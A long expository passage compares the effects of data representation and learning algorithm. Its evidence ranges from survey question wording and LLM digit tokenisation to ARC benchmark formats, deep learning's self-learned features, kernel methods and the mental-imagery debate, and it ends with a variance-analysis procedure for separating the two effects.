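Counts also give people less to calculate. The 8 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80, and whoever wrote the question has already done that multiplication. Counts from separate groups, such as "80 in every 100 women with cancer" and "96 in every 1,000 without", would not save this step, because people would still have to account for how rare cancer is. So part of the improvement comes from the simpler calculation rather than from how the information looks.

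### Asking about tasks or occupations

The wording of a question can also change the answer when nobody knows the right one. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 for tasks and by 2138 for occupations.

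Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore have been no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and the gap remained:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
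| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These forecasts are now dated, but they show how large an effect wording can have. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. Within the 2023 survey, asking about tasks rather than occupations changed the forecast date by 69 years.

Besides seeing different wording, the researchers who forecast occupations first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind things that nobody would list as tasks. Someone who thinks a job is more than its tasks can give a later date for occupations without contradiction. For everyone else, the two dates conflict, and the answers don't show which one they would keep if they noticed.

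### Digits in groups of three

Language models allow a cleaner test than people do, because a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Researchers can give one model the same problem in every form, then keep the form fixed and change the model.

Part of a problem's form is hidden from the user. Before a model gets any text, a program called a *tokeniser* cuts it into pieces, or *tokens*, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The list usually contains common words and parts of words, but designers treat digits in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for groups of up to three digits.

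Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied how this grouping affects addition. The tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into threes from the left, whereas people put commas in from the right. Adding commas to the question forces the tokeniser to group digits the way people do. These are the tokens for one sum, leaving out the tokens for the commas themselves:

| | Without commas | With commas |
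|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it. Without them, the groups do not line up. The first two groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, or 1183 after a carry, but the first token of the answer holds only 118, so the last digit goes at the start of the next token. *IGC* (2025) describes a related problem in Llama 3.1, where grouping from the left makes the place value of each token depend on the length of the number.

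Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, along with eight worked examples each time.

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Adding commas raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it by 8.8 points without commas and 1.1 with them. The form mattered more than the model here, though the 1.1-point gain is small partly because GPT-3.5 with commas was already close to 100 per cent accurate.

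Commas seem to have helped because they changed how the digits were grouped, not because they are common in the text that models learn from. Spaces, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, and separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. The mistakes are also evidence that the grouping mattered. When the answer had more digits than either number, as in the table, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 per cent of the time without commas. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, which is where the second token begins. When the answer was no longer than the longer number, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas.

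When its examples showed it how to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the numbers already had commas. So it could change the numbers to a better form but did not do so unprompted. The gap between numbers with and without commas was much smaller in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a poor grouping of digits.

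### Prompt format

Researchers test language models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the format of the questions can greatly change the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites earlier work in which small format changes altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the symbol between the worked examples in the prompt.

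These figures are gaps between the best and worst formats, often on the tasks where format matters most. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests in Finnish, changing the wording of the prompt moved the models' average score on one reading task from about 0.37 to 0.57. On many other tasks, different wordings gave similar scores.

A change of format can lower a model's score even when the model solves the problem equally well, because a program usually marks the answers and counts a question as wrong if it cannot find an answer in the text. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, presenting the same questions in five formats. Format affected some models far more than others, and much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the program could read the answer.

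*dQwen3.5* (2026) reports results that can be used to compare the effect of format with the effect of model choice. It covers small *diffusion* language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Each model solved the same short programming problems twice, once with the benchmark's own markers around the code and once with the marks programmers normally use. The five models of about 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.2 and 5 points higher with the usual marks. The gap between the best and worst of the five was 5 points with the benchmark's markers and 2.6 with the usual marks, and CoDA moved from third place to first. The format therefore mattered about as much as the choice among similar models, although differences this small could partly be chance.

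Model size mattered more than format. Within the same family, increasing the model from about 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 billion added between 7 and 12 points, depending on the format and the amount of training. The report on these models concludes that format leaves the overall picture broadly unchanged, which is fair for the comparison of sizes but not for the ranking of the five similar models.

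### Puzzles as digits, symbols and pictures

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the grids as pictures, while language models usually get them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

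When a puzzle grid is written as rows of digits, two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart, which makes shapes harder for a language model to detect. Xu (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, used a separate program to list the objects in each grid, which nearly doubled GPT-4's performance on a simple set of the puzzles. The solver in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) used a reduced list of tokens so that neighbouring digits could not merge into one token. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a poor choice of text format lowered performance by about 10 per cent compared with comma-separated values, and listing only the coordinates of the coloured cells was considerably worse.

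Pictures seem the natural remedy, but they made things much worse in a test by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each based on a single idea such as "inside and outside". This is how often each model produced the right grid:

| Solver | Digits | Pictures |
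|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | Not tested | 73% |

Switching between digits and pictures changed each model's score by 55 to 72 points. Scores differed between models by at most 17 points with digits and 1.4 with pictures. Letting o3 write and run code raised its score with pictures to 29.2 per cent, partly because it could use image-processing software.

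These scores understate how often the models found the rule from pictures. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words. With pictures and code, o3 gave the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles, and Gemini gave it for 23.5 per cent, although only 5.8 per cent of Gemini's grids were correct.

Digits brought a different problem. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, working from digits, proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. The colours have no order in a picture, but the digits that stand for them do, so the encoding made a rule available that nobody had intended. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. (Nobody has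 given people the digits, and they might make similar mistakes.)

A follow-up by the same team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each version of ARC. Its average accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the first version and from 23 to 15 per cent on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The symbols contain the same information as the digits. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had trained on ARC puzzles written in digits.

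For comparison, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists 90.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro and 84.7 for Gemini 3 Flash on the original puzzles, and 54.2 and 33.6 on the second version. Changing the symbols lowered accuracy by more than the gap between these two models on the original puzzles (5.8 points), and by less than the gap on the second version (20.6 points). The comparison is rough, because the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

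Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, separated finding the rule from applying it. These are the percentages of ARC puzzles solved:

| Model | Find the rule from digits, apply it to digits | Find it from pictures, apply it to digits | Find it from pictures, apply it to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
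| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures helped every model find the rule, by about 3 points, probably because they make shapes and symmetry easy to see. But they made the rule much harder to apply, because the models often confused a cell with its neighbours. The best form therefore depends on the step, and a single score for "text" or "pictures" hides these opposite effects.

The choice of model had a larger effect here than in the ConceptARC test. Changing the form changed each model's score by 7 to 21 points, whereas replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini added 19 to 32 points, depending on the form. Much of the difference between the two tests comes from the choice of models to compare. All three models in the ConceptARC table are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, while GPT-4o is not.

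### Games that the solver has to figure out

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player gets a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells after every move and has to discover the goal. The scoring squares the ratio of the moves people need to the moves the player takes, so taking twice as many moves earns a quarter of the credit. A model's score therefore drops quickly if the form in which it gets the grid leads it to waste moves.

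Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that how a model perceives the grid matters more than how well it plans. On the opening level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 moves when it got the grid as numbers. When it got a picture instead, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. Adding a list of the picture's contents brought this to 12, and also letting the model write search programs brought it to 6. People take about 10. However, the test covered only one model on one level, with a single trial.

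Banwait also graded eight ways of describing a game against an answer key. The best description scored 25 points out of 28, and a plain listing of the cells scored 3. These points measure how much information a description gives the model, not how well the model plays. In runs on the 25 public games, Banwait's agent scored 59.4 per cent without the best description and 63.5 per cent with it. This much smaller gain suggests that the rest of the agent, including its ability to write code, could make up for most of what the description supplied.

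The biggest differences come from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it receives and what it can do. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games by itself and 85.1 per cent inside a harness, a gain of about 72 points. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 per cent in a similar set-up, about 35 points below the newer model. The harness also added memory and the ability to run code, so this is not a pure comparison of forms. One of its instructions was to write a program that reduces each grid to the few facts that matter in that game, so the model had to design part of its own representation.

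The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, lists scores that depend on harnesses built for these games separately from its official leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns against treating such scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. It also predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will become part of the models' own services, as happened with prompting models to reason step by step.

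## Choosing the learner, and whether it can make up for the representation

The decisions described so far would matter much less if an algorithm could learn a good representation itself. Deep learning is the best evidence that it can, and so the best argument against the view that representation matters more than the algorithm.

### A network that makes its own features

A *neural network* consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, *ReLU*, keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer can usually draw only straight boundaries, like the learner that failed on the disc and the ring, so the earlier layers have to turn the input into features for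 which straight boundaries are enough.

The bell that rings when exactly one of two lamps is on makes a small example. Let A and B be 1 when their lamps are on and 0 when they are off. No cut-off on a weighted sum of A and B separates the panels that ring from the ones that don't. A network can do it with two units in the middle:

| Lamps on | Unit 1: A + B | Unit 2: A + B − 1, or 0 if negative | Unit 1 − 2 × Unit 2 | Bell |
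|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rings |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | Silent |

Unit 2 has become a feature that means "both lamps are on", and a weighted sum that includes it is enough to compute the rule. The rule learner in the earlier example could state the rule briefly only after someone added "xor" to its vocabulary.

A person can set these weights by hand, but programs normally set them by *gradient descent*, starting from random weights. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on the examples, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times. The calculation runs back through every layer, so an error in the final answer also changes the features.

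For years, people designed the features for image classifiers by hand. One popular set, SIFT, finds distinctive points in a picture and records the directions of the edges around them. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and used them to sort other photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five guesses. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, which took pixels as input, was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the pictures. The runner-up, which combined classifiers that used hand-designed features, was wrong on 26.2 per cent. Many units in the network's first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of colour without being programmed to.

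This result supports both sides of the dispute. The network was a better learner because it was better at finding a representation, but its designers had also supplied some knowledge about pictures. The network was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small detectors at every position, so it did not have to learn to recognize edges separately in each part of a picture. They also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, which taught it that these changes do not affect what object a photograph shows.

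### General methods and more computing power

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that image recognition was one case of a pattern in seventy years of AI research. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition against systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

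Sutton explained the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case building in their own knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. This helps at first, but computing power grows a great deal over a few years, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that stop it from using the extra power. A simpler method that can use that power then overtakes the more complicated system. He concluded that people should build in only methods for finding structure, not the structure they have already found.

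Even Sutton's account of vision keeps some built-in assumptions, since he describes modern networks as using convolution and certain kinds of invariance. In 2020 Google researchers removed most of these. They cut pictures into patches and gave them to a *transformer*, a general-purpose network that had worked well on text. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million pictures and better after training on 300 million. This fits Sutton's argument and gives an idea of how much data an assumption about pictures can save.

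His examples also favour general methods because a chessboard completely describes the position, the rules settle who has won, and a program can play as many games against itself as needed. The hospital software that ranked patients by cost had none of these advantages, and more computing power would not have corrected its target. Sutton's lesson is strong evidence about how much work a solver needs with a given representation, but it does not help when the data leave something out or measure the wrong thing.

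### Seven learners on the same words

People who compare learners usually hold the representation fixed. *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* (Mooney, 1996) is an early and careful example. The task was to decide which of six senses "line" had in a sentence, such as a phone line, a line of text or a product line. Mooney described each of 2,094 cases by 2,859 yes-or-no features, which recorded whether a particular word stem appeared in that sentence or the one before it. He then trained and tested seven learners on the same ten random splits of the data.

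*Naive Bayes* and the *perceptron* did significantly better than the other algorithms, however many training examples they had. Naive Bayes treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and combines the probabilities, while the perceptron gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Decision trees and rule learners did worse, apparently because they based each decision on a small share of the words. Nearest neighbour used all the words but counted them equally. Mooney concluded that the task needed weighted evidence from every word.

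The choice of learner clearly mattered here, but Mooney used the same features throughout, so the experiment could not compare the effect of the learner with that of the features. For instance, none of the seven learners could use word order.

Mooney also explains differences between learners in terms of representation. Each learner in effect has its own vocabulary, and the length of a rule depends on that vocabulary, as it did for the bell. Some stretches of DNA switch on a gene if enough of several possible chemical bonds form. A perceptron can express a condition such as "at least 5 of these 10" with ten equal weights and a cut-off, whereas a learner that lists combinations must list 252.

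### Networks that practised first

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) varied the form of the data, the kind of network, and the weights from which training starts. These weights are normally random. In *meta-learning*, a network first trains on many related tasks, which adjusts its starting weights and learning rates until it can learn a new task of the same kind in very few steps.

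They meta-trained 430 models with four *architectures*, or ways of wiring a network. A *multilayer perceptron* connects every unit to every unit in the next layer and builds in almost no assumptions about the input. A *convolutional network* is designed for input arranged in a grid, such as a picture. An *LSTM* processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory, while a *transformer* processes all the items at once.

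The simplest task used 16 objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. The network saw a few objects, each labelled by whether it fitted a hidden rule, and had to label others. It received each object either as a small picture or as four bits, one for each property. The networks with random starting weights had 200 training steps, and the meta-learned ones had one. These are the percentages of correct labels after five examples.

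| Architecture | Random start, pictures | Random start, bits | Meta-learned, pictures | Meta-learned, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.5 | 67.1 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Convolutional network | 71.7 | Not tested | 84.2 | Not tested |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 73.4 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| Transformer | 71.6 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |

Scores range from 63.5 to 73.4 per cent when training starts from random weights, and only from 82.3 to 85.8 when it starts from meta-learned weights. Switching between pictures and bits changed an architecture's score by at most 3.6 points without meta-learning and at most 0.7 with it. Meta-learning raised scores by 12 to 19 points. On this task, it made up for nearly all of the difference between the two representations.

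The two forms were not very far apart, though, because there were only 16 different pictures, which a network could easily tell apart. The researchers also built information into the practice. They generated the hidden rules from a grammar, which is a vocabulary of basic terms with ways of combining them, and used the same grammar for practice and for the test. They were still choosing a vocabulary, but in the program that generated the exercises instead of in the learner's rule language.

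Practice helped less evenly when the task was harder. In one test, the networks saw five examples of each of 20 handwritten characters and had to classify new examples, so guessing would score 5 per cent.

| Architecture | Random start | Practice on all 30 training alphabets | Practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
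| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

With broad practice, the transformer closed most of a 62-point gap to the convolutional network. The LSTM did not, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly, from 65 points to 69. When the practice covered only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34. An architecture suited to pictures seems to matter most when the practice does not cover the later tasks.

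In the last task, the networks had to work out a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. Meta-learning removed most of the large differences between architectures, and LSTMs usually did best. The networks did fairly well when trained on odd divisors up to 40 and tested on even ones, but every architecture failed badly when trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that starting weights can override architecture in some settings, but that substantial differences between architectures remain when a network has to go far beyond its training.

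### Where a network's preferences come from

Like any learner, a large network needs some preference among the functions that fit its training data, and its preference usually works well on new cases. If that preference comes from the network's architecture, it is closer to representational bias, because it depends on which functions the network can express easily. If it comes from gradient descent, it is procedural bias.

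Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, attributed deep learning's generalization to the network's architecture. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions come from vastly more settings than others.

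They tested this with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Random weights produced some functions repeatedly, whereas if every function were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. The frequencies followed a simple curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression measure gave them short descriptions. A larger convolutional network showed a similar pattern on 1,000 photographs.

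A network with random weights is therefore biased towards simple functions before any training. Another early study, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), proved that such networks compute functions that are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, but added that not every simple function is likely. So "simple" here means simple for that kind of network.

To get from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent chooses among the weight settings that fit the data almost as if at random. Researchers have tested this assumption with a method called *Guess and Check*, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among the weight settings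 that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that generalise badly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the tasks Chiang's group used were very simple. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, and they attributed the earlier result to how Chiang's group had set up the weights and measured the error.

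Guess and Check is impractical with more than a few dozen examples, because almost no random network fits them all. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, handled more examples by estimating what it would find. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, the smallest of which had about 76,000 weights. Their program moved from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time, and kept adding penalties to the accuracy levels it had already visited, which forced it to reach rare ones. They then estimated how many networks there were at each level from the size of the penalties. Some runs took more than three weeks.

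These are the results for the smallest network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where guessing scores 10 per cent:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them all | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three networks, on both digits and pictures of clothes. But it was still between 5 and 14 points at 600, and for some of the networks it had widened a little since 300. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Six hundred images is a very small training set, and networks in practical use do not have weights limited to two values, so these results show a trend but don't measure how a modern system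 works.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified kind of network, the answer can depend on the network's shape. The task is to reconstruct a grid of numbers from a few measurements, when all the rows are mixtures of a small number of patterns. As the network gets wider, Guess and Check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent still does well. Even the narrowest network they considered can express every grid, so in this case the good result has to come from the procedure. They also proved, under somewhat narrower conditions, that Guess and Check improves until it is perfect when the network gets deeper instead.

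In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the preference for simple functions is a good one. They side with those who attribute this preference to the architecture, particularly the activation function, which is the fixed function inside each unit. Instead of using ReLU, they learned the shape of that function for each dataset. For image classification, the learned functions were very close to those already in use, and accuracy hardly changed.

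They then gave networks the same pictures but asked for the category as a number. For a handwritten "3", a network had to output a value near 3 instead of choosing "3" from a list of ten, and accuracy fell. Writing the answer as a number puts 3 between 2 and 4, an order that has no useful relation to what the digits look like, and the network needs a more jagged function to fit it. This change in encoding turned a well-suited learner into a poor one. The learned functions clearly helped here, recovering part of the lost accuracy.

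Learned functions also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data on which ordinary networks often trail decision trees. The best results came from learning a separate function for each column and applying it before the data reached the network. These functions are a change to the learner because training produced them, but they also transform the data in the way a person does by taking the logarithm of a salary column before training.

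### One program, two descriptions

The *kernel trick* has the same ambiguity in an exact form. Some learners that draw a straight boundary use the coordinates of points only through the *dot product* of pairs of points, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

Squaring every dot product, so that 5 becomes 25, gives the same result as first turning each point (x, y) into three features, x², √2·xy and y², and then taking the ordinary dot product. For the two points above, the features are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

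With the three new features, the learner can classify every point in the disc and the ring correctly, even though it still draws only flat boundaries. The equation x² + y² = 2.25 is a flat boundary in these features. In the original coordinates, it is a circle of radius 1.5 that runs through the gap between the classes.

Of the two analysts who disagreed about the disc and the ring, one could now compute the three features, give them to the old learner and credit the representation, while the other could keep x and y, switch to the squared dot product and credit the algorithm. Their programs would make identical predictions for every point, so the results could not show which analyst was right.

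The two descriptions do differ in how much computation they need. With a picture of 16 by 16 pixels and fifth powers instead of squares, the first analyst would compute about 9.5 billion features for each picture. The second multiplies 256 pairs of numbers, adds the products and takes the fifth power. Kernels became popular in the 1990s for this reason. But someone still has to choose the kernel, which amounts to choosing the features. A neural network's features, by contrast, change during training.

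### Pictures or propositions

Psychologists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what happens when people imagine something. Some thought the mind holds something like a picture. Others thought it holds *propositions*, abstract statements about a thing's parts and how they fit together. In a 1973 experiment, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

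Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showed that propositions could explain the result equally well. In one model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid a little at a time. In the other, it stores a list of statements about lines and angles, including the direction of the letter's axis, and changes that angle a little at a time. Both models take more steps when the letter is tilted further, and they give the same answers.

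He then proved a general version for any theory that combines a representation with processes that work on it. A rival representation that keeps all the same distinctions can always imitate the original by converting its contents into the original form, carrying out the original process, and converting the result back. For example, a cash register that stored prices in Roman numerals could convert each price to Arabic numerals, add them, and convert the total back without the customer noticing. To match response times as well, the rival has to do the extra work quickly enough, although, as with the letters, a simpler imitation often works without any conversion. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether images are pictures or propositions, but he allowed that simplicity, efficiency or evidence from the brain might narrow the choice.

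The proof holds only if the rival representation keeps every distinction that the original draws. A record of each point's direction from the centre cannot imitate a record of its position, whatever process uses it, because it leaves out distance. A change of process can therefore offset differences in how easily a solver reaches an answer, but not limits on which answers the representation lets it reach.

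Hayes-Roth soon objected in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that there is an invertible function between the corresponding states of rival theories. Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading defender of propositions, already agreed that a representation can be judged only together with its processes. But he thought that matching people's responses was too weak a test, and that a theorist must also say which operations are a fixed part of the mind's basic workings, a claim that evidence can test. He argued that an operation cannot be fixed if it changes with what people know or want. A model in which people rotate mental pictures would then have to explain why their beliefs about rotating objects affect the result. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning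 representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn's demand is easier to meet for computer programs than for minds, because we can read a program and count its steps. We could open the cash register, find the Roman numerals and see what the machine does. But the two analysts with the disc and the ring still wouldn't know how to divide the credit between the representation and the algorithm.

### One learning rule or two

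*Representing absence of evidence* (2020) shows how this can affect a scientific conclusion. It reexamines experiments by Anne Hsu and Thomas Griffiths on whether learners can tell that a sentence is wrong from never hearing it.

Hsu and Griffiths taught two groups of students a small invented language. Both groups saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. The first group read each sentence and guessed whether it was grammatical before finding out. The second group knew in advance, because an adult's voice always spoke grammatically and a child's voice never did. One kind of sentence never appeared in training, and the first group was more likely to accept it afterwards. Hsu and Griffiths had a model for each group, and the models differed in the same way. They concluded that the groups had made different assumptions about where the sentences came from, and that only the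 second group's assumption lets a learner treat the absence of a kind of sentence as evidence that it is ungrammatical.

The models also differed in more than their assumptions. The model for the sentence-first group received grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and its input recorded the verb, its position, and the combination of the two. The model for the other group received only grammatical sentences, and its input recorded only the combinations. The missing sentence was a new combination of a verb and a position that had each often appeared in grammatical sentences. Recording the verb and position separately therefore gives a model evidence for accepting the sentence that it would not have if it recorded only combinations.

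Leaving the child's ungrammatical sentences out of the modelling also mattered. The adult never used the missing sentence, which suggests that it is wrong, but the child, who was always wrong, never used it either, which suggests that it is right. Given both kinds of evidence, the second model would lean much less towards rejecting the sentence. Hsu and Griffiths left out the child's sentences because some students reported ignoring them. But the difference between the groups did not reappear in a follow-up experiment without those sentences, so the students had probably been using them.

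The reanalysis replaced both models with the *delta rule*, one of the simplest learning rules, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the error in the last prediction. Only the encoding differed between the groups, based on the order of events in each. For the sentence-first group, the rule used the whole sentence to predict whether it was grammatical. For the other group, it used the speaker's status and the current pair of words to predict the next pair. The delta rule reproduced the main pattern in all three experiments, including the groups' different reactions to the missing sentence.

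This weakens the inference from two patterns of behaviour to two ways of learning, but it doesn't show that people use the delta rule, and the paper is explicit about that. The match is qualitative, with no formal comparison, because the original data were not available. The rule also needed a learning rate of 0.2 for one group and 0.03 for the other. Since the rule predicts grammaticality in one case and words in the other, a defender of Hsu and Griffiths could reply that the two ways of learning remain in the encoding.

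## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the representation

Hsu and Griffiths's two models of grammar learning differed in their assumptions, their input and the sentences they received, so a reader could not tell which difference mattered. The usual remedy is to try every choice in combination with every other and see what happens to the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, list the representations and learners that a competent person could defend for the problem.
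2. Run every learner on every representation, with the same test cases and about the same effort spent on tuning. Repeat the runs, because a single run of each combination cannot separate a real effect from chance.
3. Split the variation in the results into a part that goes with the representation, a part that goes with the learner, and a part that depends on the pairing. Statisticians call this last part the *interaction*.
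4. Read the interaction before concluding anything from the other two parts.
5. Report the spread of the results, and if possible the result of every combination.

The scores are comparable only if every combination of representation and algorithm predicts the same target. A model of medical costs and a model of chronic conditions can each predict their own target well, so comparing their accuracy is no use. When the targets differ, researchers should compare the conclusions, such as which patients get a place on the programme.

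### A grid of two representations and two learners

Suppose that two learners, A and B, each try a prediction task twice, once with the raw columns of a table and once with features that an expert has engineered. These are the percentages they get right:

| | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Engineered features | 88 | 90 | 89 |
| Average | 74 | 85 | 79.5 |

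To split the variation, we square each score's distance from the overall average of 79.5 and add up the four squares, which gives 563. The averages for the two representations, 70 and 89, are each 9.5 from the overall average. Counting the squared distance once for each of the four scores gives 4 × 9.5² = 361. The learners' averages, 74 and 85, are each 5.5 away, which gives 4 × 5.5² = 121. The remaining 81 is the interaction. The representation therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variation, the learner for 21 per cent and the interaction for 14 per cent. This calculation is called the *analysis of variance*, and most of the percentages of explained variation in the earlier sections come from it.

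Starting from learner A with raw features, switching to learner B gains 20 points, and switching to engineered features gains 28. Making both changes gains only 30 points, not the 48 that the separate gains add up to. The changes interact because each fixes part of what the other would have fixed.

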